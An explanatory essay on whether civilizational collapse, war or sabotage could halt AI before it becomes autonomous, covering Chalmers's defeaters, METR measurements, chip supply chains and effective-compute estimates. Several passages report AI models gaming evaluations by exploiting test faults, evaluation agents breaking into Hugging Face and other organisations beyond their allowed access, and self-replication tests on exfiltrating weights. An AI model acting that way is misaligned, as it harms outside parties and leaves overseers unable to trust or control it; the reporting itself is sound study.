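# Could a collapse of civilization or deliberate sabotage halt AI before it becomes autonomous?

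## What would it mean to halt AI before it becomes autonomous?

Artificial intelligence (AI) is the field that builds computer systems to do work that would otherwise require human thought. Frontier AI means the most capable of these systems at a given time. Most are currently large language models, programs that learn from vast amounts of text and can then write, reason and operate software. Many researchers expect later systems to be autonomous, meaning that they would pursue goals over long periods without human direction. Development would have to continue until someone builds such a system, and a war, a financial collapse, a treaty or deliberate damage to data centres could each interrupt it first.

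Developers produce a frontier model in a training run. They start with a network of numbers set at random, feed it text, and have a program adjust the numbers whenever the network predicts the next word badly. This goes on for weeks or months across many thousands of specialised chips. In a later stage, reinforcement learning, the developers give the model tasks and strengthen whatever led to success. People in the field call the computing power this takes "compute". Training produces a file of numbers, the model weights. Anyone who has the file and enough chips can run the model, and copying the file costs next to nothing. An agent is a model joined to software that lets it use tools and take many steps in a row.

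If someone wrecks a training run, its owner loses that run but keeps every earlier model. Destroying a data centre does not destroy a model if copies of its weights are stored elsewhere.

Few companies work at the frontier. *GDPx* (Kan, Megalaa and Patel, 2026) tested leading models on long professional tasks in eleven fields, from chip design to law. Four American companies (Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and Meta) made the top five models, according to the ranking in Tamindir's *En İyi Yapay Zeka Ajanı Yeni Testte Yüzde 12'yi Geçemedi* (2026). Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 scored highest, at 12%. Two Chinese models, DeepSeek 4.1 Flash and GLM 5.3, scored 5.4% and 2.7%.

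### Chalmers's argument and its defeaters

The philosopher David Chalmers built the possibility of an interruption into his argument that machines will overtake people. Chalmers (2010), in *The Singularity*, used three grades of machine. "AI" is at least as intelligent as an average human, "AI+" is more intelligent than the most intelligent human, and "AI++", or superintelligence, is as far beyond the most intelligent human as that person is beyond a mouse. He argued from three premises, and to each he attached the words "absent defeaters":

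1. People will build AI before long.
2. Once AI exists, AI+ will follow soon after.
3. Once AI+ exists, AI++ will follow soon after.

The argument concludes that there will be superintelligence before too long, absent defeaters. Its third premise rests on the statistician I. J. Good's idea that a machine better than people at designing machines can design an even better one, and so on.

Chalmers defines a defeater as anything that prevents intelligent systems, human or artificial, from using their capacity to create intelligent systems. The definition excludes limits on the capacity itself, such as a ceiling on intelligence just above the human level, or gains in intelligence that bring ever smaller gains in design skill. Chalmers called these "structural obstacles" and treated them separately. If a defeater were anything at all that prevents superintelligence, his argument would be nearly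 trivial. A post on the philosophy blog Rationally Speaking (2009) had interpreted an earlier talk that way, and had also complained that Chalmers refused to define his three grades of AI. His paper defines both the grades and defeaters, but it doesn't estimate how likely defeaters are. Prinz (2013) pointed out in a reply that superintelligence can be no more likely than the absence of defeaters.

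Chalmers sorted defeaters by the principle that people who can do something will do it if they want to enough and circumstances allow. A defeater must therefore affect either their circumstances or their motivation.

Situational defeaters are circumstances that could halt AI, including disasters, such as a global war that stops technological progress, and shortages of resources. Chalmers said he could not exclude a disaster. He worried less about shortages because he thought foreseeable energy supplies would probably last through many generations of AI+. Motivational defeaters arise from what people want. Most people might become disinclined to build AI as it draws near, or somebody might use legal, financial or military means to prevent it.

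He judged motivational defeaters the most likely, though he thought it "far from obvious" that there would be any, and he doubted that active prevention could succeed indefinitely. He presented this ranking as his own opinion and gave little argument for it, and one of his footnotes counts against it. There he reports asking cadets and staff at West Point, whose consensus was that the US government would not try to prevent AI, because doing so would only make it more likely that a foreign power built it first. Prevention would have to permanently restrain everyone able to build AI. A single disaster could also halt AI for good, but only if it left nobody able to start again.

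Readers of Chalmers's argument tend to underestimate how much its time scale matters. "Before long" means within centuries, and "soon after" means within decades. Chalmers put the chance of human-level AI before 2100 at somewhat over one half. A nuclear war that set technology back by eighty years would be a catastrophe for everyone alive, but his conclusion could still hold. Most of the interruptions people discuss would change only the date in his argument.

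Chalmers's three grades also measure intelligence, not autonomy. He allowed that people might build a very capable system that answers questions or carries out set tasks but has no goals of its own. He expected this to be unstable in the long run, because someone would eventually build systems with capacities like ours. If he is right, a world that stopped at obedient AI would have delayed autonomous AI, and would have to keep deciding not to build it.

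### Slowing, pausing, setting back, ending

"Halt" covers at least four outcomes. Progress can slow while work continues, for instance because chips cost more or funders grow cautious. Developers can pause, keeping their staff, chips and weights, and resume later. The loss of factories, data centres or skills can set development back by years, because people must rebuild them before going on. Or development can end permanently, so that nobody ever builds an autonomous system.

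Suppose, for illustration, that an AI capability must double six more times to reach the threshold for autonomy, and that it doubles every four months. It would reach the threshold in 24 months. A one-year pause would extend that to 36 months. Slowing progress to one doubling every seven months would extend it to 42, so a slowdown can delay the threshold longer than a one-year halt. If a war erased two doublings of progress and rebuilding took two years before progress resumed at the original rate, the wait would be 56 months. The capability still reaches the threshold in each case. A permanent halt would also require something that kept anyone from resuming development.

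Each outcome can also be local or global. If Anthropic had stopped work on the day of the GDPx results, Google would have been close behind, with Gemini 4 Carbon scoring 1.1 points lower. That gap is only a rough guide, because safety filters held down some models' scores. A halt in one company or country mostly changes who reaches the threshold and how long it takes, which is close to the worry that Chalmers heard from cadets and staff at West Point. The halt becomes global only if the others stop too, or if they cannot work without something that the halted company or country supplied.

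### Working for long periods unsupervised

People use "autonomous" in three senses, and AI systems are closer to meeting some than others. The weakest sense is the ability to do long tasks without supervision.

The best-known measure comes from METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research), a nonprofit in Berkeley, California. METR pays skilled people to do a set of software tasks and records how long they take. It then has AI agents attempt the same tasks and fits a curve to the results. As METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains, the 50% time horizon is the length of task, in human working time, at which the curve predicts that the agent succeeds half the time. In symbols, the chance of success on a task that takes a person time t is roughly

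p(t) = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^β)

where h is the 50% horizon and β measures how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. For OpenAI's GPT-5, from August 2025, h was about 2 hours 17 minutes. When METR added an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview in May 2026, it attached a warning that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with its tasks.

The name "time horizon" misleads people. It measures the difficulty of the tasks an agent can do, and METR says it is not the length of time an agent can act on its own. Agents usually finish the tasks they can do several times faster than a person would. The tasks are also self-contained, with clear instructions and answers that a computer can score. For the longest tasks, the human times are mostly estimates. When METR (2026) announced the current version of the test in January, it had measured human times for only 5 of the 31 tasks of eight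 hours or more.

Cheating makes some measurements unusable. In June METR (2026) tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and found that the model's time horizon depended heavily on how METR counted runs in which it exploited faults in the test or used forbidden strategies. METR detected more cheating by Sol than by any other public model it had tested with the same agent software.

METR released a larger set of tests in November, including much longer tasks and some that require judgment. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reports that these capabilities are also getting harder to measure. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), the exponential trend continued on some capabilities, but models did worse on tasks that required judgment. When asked to design new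 evaluations for METR's researchers, the models produced none that the researchers considered useful.

Figures from inside the companies are lower still. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) estimates that between March and October, the share of research tasks agents completed on their own rose from 23% to 46% for tasks that would take a person two to four hours, and from 13% to 35% for tasks of four to eight hours. Success varied widely by type of work, with 79% for monitoring training runs and 25% for writing the code that serves models to users. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, the writer Ramez Naam calculates that requiring 80% success shortens the tasks to about nine minutes at Google and sixteen at OpenAI, after adjusting the OpenAI figure upward for ambiguous requests and broken tools. He says extrapolations from METR's chart are 33 to 41 times higher.

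OpenAI's figures and Naam's are compatible. On real work, the success rate seems to fall slowly as tasks get longer (a small β in the formula above), so an agent can complete close to half of three-hour tasks and still fail one in five 15-minute tasks. The 80% figure is probably the better guide for unsupervised work, though even 80% is a poor success rate for work that nobody will check.

AI research matters most here, because a system that could do it alone would need no human researchers to reach the next threshold. METR spent eleven weeks inside Anthropic studying this. Anthropic's score on its own capability index had been rising 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8 (The Indian Express, *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*, 2026). As of October 2026, METR attributed most of the acceleration to AI. Human researchers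 remained in control and used the models largely as assistants, though METR saw "some signs" that fully autonomous contributions would soon play a larger role. In a statement, Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish interpreted METR as concluding that AI cannot yet make the most important contributions to training on its own (ETV Bharat, *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls*, 2026).

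Outsiders cannot check much of this. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) opens with a notice that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. Naam cites a rival explanation from the economists Alex Imas and Luis Garicano, who find that faster growth in spending and other inputs appears to account for much of the speed-up. METR, however, is confident that faster growth in training compute was not the cause.

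On this reading, AI systems are partly autonomous. They can do hours of well-specified work alone, though they fail at a rate few employers would accept from a person, and they still need people for open-ended work that takes weeks.

### Pursuing aims that nobody assigned

In a stronger sense, an AI is autonomous if it pursues goals that no one asked it to pursue, even for ten minutes. An agent that works alone for a month but does only what its owner asked would not qualify. Capability tests don't show whether an AI is autonomous in this sense. In its pre-release evaluation of Claude Opus 5.5, METR (2026) examined what the model could do for AI research and stated that it had not tried to assess the model's alignment, meaning whether it aims at what its developers intend.

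In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was evaluating for hacking skill broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. METR published a *Brief independent investigation* of the episode in August. OpenAI had meant to keep the roughly 1,200 agents in the evaluation isolated from one another, but they exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 of them joined the attack. METR concluded that they seemed to be trying mainly to understand how the evaluation's scorer worked, rather than to steal the answers.

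OpenAI also reported a breach of its own research infrastructure on July 19, again during evaluations. *dprkay's Shortform* (dprkay, 2026) links to the company's brief account. At the end of July, Anadolu Agency reported Anthropic's disclosure that its models had broken into three outside organizations during misconfigured evaluations. Both companies then paused parts of their work.

Nobody told the agents to attack Hugging Face or gave them intermediate goals such as finding out about the scorer. But people had given them an evaluation to do well in, and on METR's account of the motive, the attack served that end. METR's finding doesn't show that the agents had an ultimate aim of their own. Similarly, when GPT-5.6 Sol cheated, it was still trying to get a good result on its task, but by a method the rules excluded. METR added in that case that cheating rates can depend on the prompts and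 software around a model as well as on the model's own tendencies. Rule-breaking is not rare. Tamindir reports that in the GDPx alignment tests, models broke at least one of the task's rules in 196 of 200 cybersecurity trials.

The distinction matters for a halt because it affects who can call one, though it made no practical difference to Hugging Face. As long as the bad behaviour grows out of assigned tasks, the people who assign the tasks can withdraw them. A system with lasting aims of its own might have a reason to keep running after its owners wanted it to stop, and it might not reveal that reason in a test. AI could therefore cross this threshold without anyone noticing at the time.

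### Surviving without human labour

The most demanding definition of autonomy is material self-sufficiency. An AI system would meet it if it could keep running with no people at all, generating its own electricity, cooling and repairing its machines, and making new chips when the old ones failed.

The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) has tested the software part of this, which is only a small part. RepliBench, its April 2025 suite of tests, divides self-replication into four jobs: obtaining money and compute, getting a copy of the model's weights out, installing it on other machines, and keeping it running there. The best model tested, Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet, had a better than even chance of succeeding at least once in ten attempts on 15 of the 20 families of tasks. The models struggled to pass identity checks and to set up copies that would last. AISI concluded that none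 of them yet posed a credible threat of self-replication, but that they were improving fast. Much stronger models have come out since, so the scores are best read as a lower bound on what current models can do.

Even a perfect score would not show whether machines could run a mine, a power station or a chip factory by themselves. People do that work today, and a model that copies itself to a rented server still depends on people to maintain the equipment and pay for the power. METR's tasks and nearly all of the incidents and measurements above involve software, and none of them shows whether machines could do this physical work.

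The answer to the title question therefore depends on the reading, and on the kind of interruption. Take a collapse that shuts down power grids and chip factories for decades. It would stop today's models. It would equally stop a system that could work alone for a year, and a system with aims of its own, because both run on equipment that people keep going. A collapse does not have to come before AI becomes autonomous in either of those senses. It has to come before AI can do without human labour, which looks like a much later date. (Whether survivors would start again is a separate matter.)

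To halt AI, a ban or sabotage would have to come earlier than a collapse of civilization, because it works only while people can find the systems and switch off or damage the machines that run them. An agent that can copy itself to computers its owners don't control, and has some reason to, makes this harder long before it could build a power station.

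## What does AI development depend on, and which losses would stop it?

An AI company needs chips and a constant supply of electricity to run them. If a data centre loses power, work there stops at once, but if chip factories fail, the company can keep using the chips it already has. Most parts of the supply chain only add to the stock of chips, so losing them would stop computing power from growing well before existing computing power shrank.

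The supply chain for AI chips has roughly four stages. A company such as Nvidia designs a chip. A factory, called a fab, makes it by using a lithography machine to project patterns of light onto a disc of silicon (a wafer), then etching and coating the wafer over many further steps. Another plant packages the processor with stacks of high-bandwidth memory, which supply data fast enough to keep the processor working. Finally, a data centre operator installs, powers and cools the finished chips.

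### Data centres and electricity

Frontier data centres are few and very large. Researchers at the University of Maryland and Sandia National Laboratory have estimated the size of eleven of them in the United States and China, according to Help Net Security's *AI sovereignty makes data centers strategic targets for cyber operations*. Project Rainier, the Anthropic and Amazon site in New Carlisle, Indiana, runs the equivalent of about 471,000 high-end processors and draws an estimated 751 megawatts. The OpenAI and Oracle site in Abilene, Texas, draws about 295 megawatts.

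If an operator lost such a building but saved the chips, it couldn't move them straight into an ordinary data centre. Racks of AI chips each draw 30 to 250 kilowatts, and those above 100 need liquid cooling. The operator would have to rebuild an older data centre before using it.

Losing Rainier would severely set back Anthropic, but its competitors would keep working. Damage confined to one region, such as the outages that Iranian attacks caused at Amazon data centres in the Gulf in March 2026, would likewise hurt some developers while others kept working.

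No single supplier dominates electricity, and each grid serves its own region. Utilities can store little of what they generate, and data centres usually keep only enough backup power to last through short outages. A grid failure is therefore the fastest way to stop AI work in one place, but stopping it everywhere would require the grids of the United States and China to fail together and stay down. Failure on that scale would be a general disaster, and the halt to AI would be a small part of the harm.

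### From the design to the finished chip

Nvidia is the largest seller of AI chips, according to the research institute Epoch AI. Google and Amazon also design their own, as do Huawei and Cambricon in China. Chip design depends on files and the engineers who understand them rather than on a factory. If Nvidia disappeared, its customers could turn to other designers. Switching can take a long time because companies must alter their software and certify the result, according to Chatham House's *A Taiwan crisis would cause far more global economic damage* (2026).

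Lithography is the narrowest bottleneck. Only one company, ASML of the Netherlands, makes the extreme-ultraviolet (EUV) machines that print the finest patterns, and it assembles them in Veldhoven. Tom's Hardware's *The global helium shortage is a direct threat* describes them as the only tools that can print features below 7 nanometres. If ASML stopped delivering, fabs could keep printing chips at today's rate for as long as they could service the machines they already own, but they could not expand much. In March 2026 the South Korean memory maker SK Hynix placed a record $7.9 billion order for EUV machines, which suggests how much planned growth depends on ASML.

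AI development depends on advanced chips, most of which are made in Taiwan. Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Company (TSMC) holds over 70% of the market for making chips that other companies design, according to Hargreaves Lansdown's *TSMC (Q3 Results)*. Estimates of Taiwan's share of advanced chips differ. Bloomberg Economics (2026) puts it at 62% of the most advanced logic chips (which calculate rather than store data), based on production capacity as of 2024. A Bloomberg columnist cited by Taiwan News says a crisis in the Taiwan Strait could cut off about 90% of advanced semiconductors. The gap probably reflects different definitions of "advanced", since Samsung and Intel also run modern chip factories.

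For AI, the higher figure is more accurate. In The Straits Times' *Taiwan chip giant TSMC says net profit hit record in third quarter* (2026), the market analyst Zavier Wong said of TSMC that "every leading AI chip still runs through its factories". Some of those factories are in Arizona, so AI depends slightly more on TSMC than on Taiwan.

A chip factory takes years to replace. TSMC announced its first Arizona factory in May 2020 and began volume production there at the end of 2024, even though it could draw on its own engineers, plenty of money and an undamaged home base. Chatham House expects alternative sources of supply to take decades, because it is considering a whole industry, with its suppliers and skilled staff, rather than a single plant.

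TSMC is working on around 25 new factories and spent $40.64 billion on equipment and other long-lived assets in the first nine months of 2026, according to Market Business News' *TSMC forecasts another sales jump after profit rises 68.7%*. Demand still exceeds supply, so there is little idle capacity elsewhere to replace lost production.

The leading AI processors can't work without high-bandwidth memory, which gets less attention than it should. Two South Korean companies, SK Hynix and Samsung, and the American company Micron make nearly all of it. A disaster in South Korea could therefore stop the output of AI chips about as thoroughly as one in Taiwan. Memory was already in severely short supply in early 2026, so there was little stock to fall back on.

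South Korea is also vulnerable to supply disruptions. According to Jacobs in *Drone strikes halt a third of the world's helium supply*, it bought nearly 65% of its helium from Qatar in 2025 and gets 90% of its imported bromine, which chipmakers use to form circuits, from Israel.

### Helium and the Gulf war of 2026

The war with Iran disrupted the supply of helium, one of these dependencies. The Strait of Hormuz effectively closed at the end of February 2026. Iranian strikes hit Ras Laffan, the Qatari gas complex that also separates out helium, and the state company QatarEnergy halted production there in early March. The world lost about a third of its helium supply within days, since Qatar had produced 63 million of the world's 190 million cubic metres in 2025.

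Fabs use helium to cool wafers and EUV machines and to carry reactive gases, because it carries heat away well and reacts with nothing. They also use it to find leaks in vacuum chambers, since its atoms slip through tiny holes. The president of Polar Semiconductor, a chipmaker in Minnesota, told CBS News' *Helium is way more important than you might think* that 40 to 50% of the machines in its fab use helium in some way and that everything would shut down without it. The physicist Moses Chan said in Marketplace's *Can chip manufacturers find an alternative to helium?* (2026) that neon could do some of the cooling, but at perhaps 10,000 times the cost.

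Helium is also hard to stockpile. The containers that carry liquid helium hold it for about 45 days before it boils off, according to Báo Hà Tĩnh's *Khủng hoảng heli bủa vây ngành chip và bán dẫn*. Suppliers keep larger reserves in underground salt caverns, but the US government sold its reserve in 2024.

Taiwan looked badly exposed to a helium shortage. *Taiwan's semiconductor sector enters 2026 helium crunch* (Hsiao, 2026) reports that Taiwan bought nearly 88% of its rare-gas imports from Qatar in 2025, up from 46% in 2021. In March, Tom's Hardware described the industry as having only weeks before its stockpiles ran out.

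Eight months later, chip output had not collapsed. A chemist told Marketplace in November that she hadn't heard of any company shutting its plants, and SK Hynix had said earlier in the year that there was "almost no chance" the shortage would affect it. TSMC had its best quarter ever between July and September, with revenue up 41% in dollars on the year before. That makes a serious interruption unlikely, though revenue is an imperfect measure, because a company can earn more by raising prices, and sales figures leave out any chips that fabs would have made with more helium.

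Taiwan depends on imported energy, and Qatar's Ras Laffan is the world's largest natural gas facility. Yet the same results suggest that the loss of Qatari gas did not leave Taiwan's fabs short of power for long, because TSMC could hardly have sold as much as it did if they had been.

Chipmakers coped by drawing on helium stocks and changing suppliers. The United States produced about 43% of the world's helium in 2025. Its share of Taiwan's imports of helium and similar gases rose from under 4% in 2025 to nearly 60% in the first half of 2026, according to 聯合新聞網's *晶片製造少不了 供應卻吃緊 美能源部將氦氣列關鍵材料清單*. Wang (2026) reported in *US becomes top helium source for Taiwan, South Korea and Japan* that the United States also became the leading source for South Korea and Japan.

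Chipmakers could also outbid other users. They consume about a fifth of the world's helium, so the two-thirds of supply that remained was more than three times what they needed, assuming suppliers could purify and deliver it. Spot prices tripled. The American supplier Airgas told one customer to expect at most half the helium it normally needed each month, plus a surcharge, according to Hindustan Times' *Iran War Chokes Off Helium Supply Critical for AI*. A University of Chicago laboratory's supplier also offered it half of the previous year's volume, so the laboratory had to choose which machines to give up.

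The shortage continues, and chipmakers have exchanged one dependency for another. A single plant in Wyoming supplies most American helium, according to CBS News. China temporarily banned helium exports on July 10. Hsiao (2026), in *China's temporary helium export ban*, took this as a sign that Beijing expected the supply risk to last. One of Polar's three suppliers has rationed helium. Repairs at Ras Laffan will take at least three years by one Qatari estimate and up to five by another, but the physical damage itself reduces Qatar's annual exports by only 14%. Most of the missing helium could return once ships can pass through the strait and the undamaged parts of the plant restart.

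Fabs cannot run without helium, but they kept running when the world lost a third of its supply. Other countries produced plenty, and AI chipmakers could pay more for it than almost anyone else. Neither advantage would help if ASML stopped making EUV machines, because no other company makes them.

### Losing Taiwan

A blockade or invasion of Taiwan would remove something much harder to replace. Bloomberg Economics models each as lasting a year, a length it chose for convenience. It thinks a war of a few months is plausible and expects a blockade to be broken or lifted well within a year.

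A blockade of Taiwan would stop ships and aircraft from taking chips out or bringing in what the fabs need. The world would lose 62% of its most advanced logic chips and 31% of less advanced ones, and chip inventories would run out within weeks. If the fabs are intact, recovery can begin as soon as the blockade ends, but restarting exports could take months if the fabs have stood idle for lack of materials.

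A war would do more lasting harm than a blockade. Many military targets in Taiwan are close to economic hubs, so even accurate strikes might damage the fabs. Cyberattacks could cut off their power and water, and engineers might refuse to work under siege. Bloomberg Economics also assumes that China would stop exporting its own chips, and that fabs elsewhere would run short of the materials and packaging they get from Taiwan. In its scenario, production of advanced electronics outside China falls by 75%, compared with 60% in a blockade.

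Bloomberg estimates that a war would cost $10.6 trillion in the first year, or 9.6% of world output, and that a blockade would cost 5.3%. Chatham House gives figures of nearly 10% and 5%, but these also come from Bloomberg, so they aren't independent support. Rhodium Group has separately estimated the economic activity a blockade would put at risk, and calls its estimate conservative and partial because it leaves out sanctions and military escalation.

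The cost of a war depends heavily on how far production falls when chips run short. Bloomberg Economics assumes that output in the industries that use chips falls in proportion to the supply. If all those industries stopped, the cost would exceed 15% of world output. Stockpiles would reduce the losses.

On the 2024 figures, 38% of advanced logic capacity lies outside Taiwan. That probably overstates what AI developers could get from fabs there in 2027, because much of that capacity makes phone and computer chips on other manufacturing processes. An Nvidia chip designed for TSMC's process would need reworking before Samsung or Intel could make it. TSMC's Arizona fabs could avoid some of that work, but their chips would still need packaging and memory.

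Advanced chip production is slowly spreading beyond Taiwan. Bloomberg's analysts estimate that a loss of Taiwanese chips would put up to 1.9 million German cars at risk in 2026, but about one million in 2030, as advanced production grows in the United States and Europe. If AI chip production spread at the same pace, factories elsewhere would still be far from able to replace Taiwan's by 2027.

AI developers might get first call on the remaining chips, as chipmakers did with helium. High-performance computing already provides 68% of TSMC's revenue, so AI buyers can clearly pay. In a war, however, governments would want chips for weapons, and the highest bidder might not get them.

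### A world with no new chips

If every fab stopped making AI chips, developers would still have their existing chips, minus those that failed, and could keep looking for better methods. Chips and methods both count toward what the field calls effective compute, which is physical computing power multiplied by the efficiency gained from better algorithms and data. If researchers find a way to reach the same capability with a third of the compute, effective compute triples even with no new chips.

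Let g be the factor by which training compute normally grows each year, a the yearly gain from better methods, and s the share of chips that survive a year. Effective compute normally grows by a × g each year. After a total cut-off, it grows by a × s. To achieve what would have taken three normal years then takes T years, where

(a × s)^T = (a × g)^3, so T = 3 × ln(a × g) / ln(a × s)

If, in round numbers, training compute grows 5x a year and methods improve 3x a year, effective compute grows 15x a year, or about 3,400x in three years. If the supply of new chips were cut off and 9% of existing chips failed each year, but methods kept improving at the same rate, effective compute would grow 2.7x a year (0.91 × 3), and the same 3,400x would take about eight years.

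The 9% comes from Meta's training of its Llama model, and SpaceDaily reported it as an annual failure rate. It seems to be based on interruptions to the run, which Glenn Lockwood describes in his notes. In 54 days, on about 16,000 chips, faulty processors interrupted the work 148 times and faulty memory 72 times. Scaled up to a year, those 220 interruptions come to about 9% of the number of chips. But some of the affected chips probably worked again after a restart or repair, so 9% is likely too high for permanent losses among new chips.

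Older machines seem to last well too. Sean Goedecke collects several claims, including one from the head of Amazon's cloud business that the business had never retired a server with A100 chips, which Nvidia made from 2020 to 2024. Google says it has eight-year-old chips still running at full utilization. An anonymous commenter reported a failure rate below 20% over six years in an academic cluster, which would be under 4% a year. None of this is systematic data, and Amazon and Google have a commercial interest in their claims because they sell computing power.

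Critics of the industry's accounting say AI chips last only two or three years, while Nvidia defends a figure of four to six. The dispute is largely about when it makes financial sense to replace chips, since owners retire working ones because newer ones do more computing with the same electricity. If the supply of new chips were cut off, there would be no newer ones to switch to. A pessimistic estimate can still treat three years as the physical lifespan and assume that a third of chips fail every year.

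*On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues, 2025) cites training compute growth of 4.1x a year among notable models, a little below the round number. Recent growth may be slower. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* notes that capabilities improved over the preceding year without much growth in training compute. If training compute had stopped growing, a cut-off would stretch three years' progress to only 3.3 years.

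The gain from better methods is by far the most uncertain input. Epoch AI finds estimates from 1.1x to 300x a year. The author's best guess is 10x, with an 80% chance that the true figure is between 2x and 50x. Several other estimates are close to 3x, including the yearly drop in development costs in Epoch AI's *Top 10 data insights and Gradient Updates of 2025*. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* lists more, including a guess of about 4x by Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025), which combines many tests into one scale of capability, found rates higher than earlier work but broadly consistent with it.

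These estimates don't all measure the same thing, so their agreement may be partly coincidence. *The Price of Progress* (2025) also finds 3x, but it measures the falling price of running models, while the calculation depends on the cost of training them.

At the high end, *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year*, from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), estimates that the compute needed to match a capability some model has already reached falls by a factor of 16 to 60 each year. Imitators can copy methods and learn from a leading model's output, so this figure is a poor guide to how fast the leaders could advance without new chips. At the low end, Gundlach's *Measuring the Dark Energy of AI Progress* estimates progress of about 1.6x a year when the data and model size stay fixed.

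With training compute normally growing 4.1x a year, these are the years needed after a total cut-off to make three years of normal progress:

| Yearly gain from better methods | 4% of chips fail each year | 9% fail | 33% fail |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.6x | 13 | 15 | 81 |
| 3x | 7.1 | 7.5 | 10.8 |
| 10x | 4.9 | 5.0 | 5.9 |

The failure rate makes little difference unless methods improve slowly. In the middle case, a total cut-off would mean that each year of normal progress took two and a half years, so if autonomous AI had been two years away, it would now be five years away.

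### Better methods also need chips

The calculation is seriously flawed because it treats the gain from better methods as independent of the supply of chips. To test this, Gundlach and colleagues replaced newer components of a small modern language model with older ones and measured how much more compute it needed to reach the same performance. Most of the newer components reduced the compute needed by less than a factor of two. All the changes together, including the move from an older design, the LSTM, to the modern transformer, made training 7.9 times as efficient. Multiplying the separate savings would have predicted 21.7 times.

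These savings fall far short of an earlier estimate, which put the total gain between 2012 and 2023 at 22,000x. Gundlach and colleagues attribute most of the difference to scale. The transformer's advantage over the LSTM grows with compute. In Epoch AI's reading of the results, it was 6.3x for runs of 10^15 operations and 26x for runs of 3 × 10^16. As developers moved to larger runs, the same invention saved them more, and researchers could easily mistake this for a steady stream of new ideas.

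At small scales, Gundlach and colleagues can account for less than 100x over those eleven years, or at most about 1.5x a year. If a cut-off froze the size of training runs, progress in methods might slow to roughly that rate. If methods normally improve 3x a year but only 1.6x once chips stop arriving, three years of normal progress would take about seven years.

Twenty years is probably too pessimistic. The experiments used models of at most 29 million parameters (the adjustable numbers in the network), and Epoch AI objects that the conclusions about large models rest on extrapolating across five orders of magnitude. A cut-off would also freeze training runs at their present, very large size, so a new method that works best at large scale would still deliver its full benefit. *Rethinking LLM Advancement* (2025) found that the most valuable past advances mostly depended on compute, but predicts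 that if hardware stopped improving, researchers would turn towards advances that don't.

Developers might use better data to get by with less compute. Epoch AI gives the example of DistilBERT, a small model trained to imitate a larger one called BERT. It kept 97% of BERT's capabilities with 3% of the training compute. But somebody had to train BERT first, so imitation is better suited to reproducing existing capabilities with less compute than to producing new ones.

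Researchers also need chips for experiments, and would compete for them with training runs and paying customers. The AI systems that now help with research would compete for them too. METR guesses that AI accounts for about 80% of the recent speed-up at Anthropic, according to Globaia's summary. Help from AI could push the yearly gain towards the bottom row of the table, but only while Anthropic could spare the chips to run it.

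The calculation also ignores the fact that a single training run uses only some of the world's chips. Training runs could keep growing for a while if companies pooled their chips or trained for longer. Rainier alone has nearly 30 times as many processors as Meta used for Llama. Companies could pool their chips only once, but if that made the largest run ten times bigger, three years of normal progress would take 5.2 years instead of 7.5.

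Hardware failures would not prevent it. When a chip fails, developers restart the run from the last saved copy of the model, the checkpoint. In Epoch AI's *Hardware failures won’t limit AI scaling*, the share of time lost is roughly

c/t + n × λ × t/2

where t is the time between checkpoints, c the time it takes to save one, n the number of chips and λ the failure rate per chip. Frequent saving wastes time, and infrequent saving means repeating more work after each failure. With example values of five seconds per save and one failure per 50,000 chip-hours, a run on 471,000 chips would do best to save about once a minute, and would lose some 16% of its time. That is a real cost, but small beside a tenfold gain.

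### How long each loss would delay AI

If the supply of new AI chips stopped completely for one year, effective compute would grow 2.7x instead of 12.3x. Normal growth would make up the difference in about seven months, or ten months if methods had improved by only 1.6x during that year. A year-long blockade of Taiwan followed by six months of restarting the fabs would therefore delay AI by roughly 11 to 15 months, even if nobody elsewhere made AI chips in the meantime. If bombing destroyed every fab and rebuilding took as long as TSMC's first Arizona plant, the delay would be about three or four years. It could be much longer if the war also killed or scattered the engineers.

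Losing part of the chip supply would do less damage than losing all of it. Suppose, for illustration, that fabs now add as many chips each year as developers already have. With 9% of chips failing each year, the stock would still grow to 3.5 times its current size in three years if ASML stopped delivering but the fabs kept up their present output. If Taiwan's fabs were gone and the rest of the world could supply 25% to 38% of the usual number of chips, the stock would grow to between 1.4 and 1.8 times its current size over the same period. With no new chips at all, it would shrink by a quarter.

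Only a loss of power or data centres across every leading country would stop frontier work outright, and work would resume when the power returned unless the chips had also been lost. Losing the fabs would take much longer to have an effect. If 9% of chips failed each year, about half would still work after seven years and 15% after twenty. Effective compute would keep rising as long as methods improved by more than about 10% a year. Once improvement fell below that rate, effective compute would decline, and development could end permanently, but only if nobody had built a working fab in the meantime.

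## How fragile are the institutions that pay for and carry out AI research?

Even with every chip factory intact, AI development would slow if companies could no longer afford new chips, or if the people who know how to train models moved on to other work. Funders have already abandoned much of AI research twice, in the 1970s and around 1990, and Germany, China and the Soviet Union each lost the work of many of their scientists within a few years.

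### The companies and their money

Much of the money for AI data centres comes from five American companies, known in the industry as hyperscalers: Amazon, Alphabet (Google's parent), Microsoft, Meta and Oracle. Some develop frontier models, and most also rent computing power to firms such as OpenAI and Anthropic. Barclays expects hyperscalers to spend about $1 trillion on buildings and equipment in 2027, according to a Bloomberg report relayed by Finance.ua.

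Universities couldn't take over frontier training if the companies stopped, because public research funding is small compared with what the companies spend. American federal agencies gave universities $59.7 billion in 2023 for research in all fields. Amazon alone spent $77.3 billion on property and equipment, presumably including some warehouses, between July and September 2026, according to Moltzen's *The $50 Billion Week and the Buildout’s Debt Challenge* (2026).

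Universities supply people, many of them from abroad. *Returning Scientists and the Emergence of Chinese Science System* (2019) cites figures showing that 83% of Chinese recipients of American science and engineering doctorates planned to stay in the United States. If they stopped coming, or went home, American companies would lose staff and Chinese ones would probably gain some.

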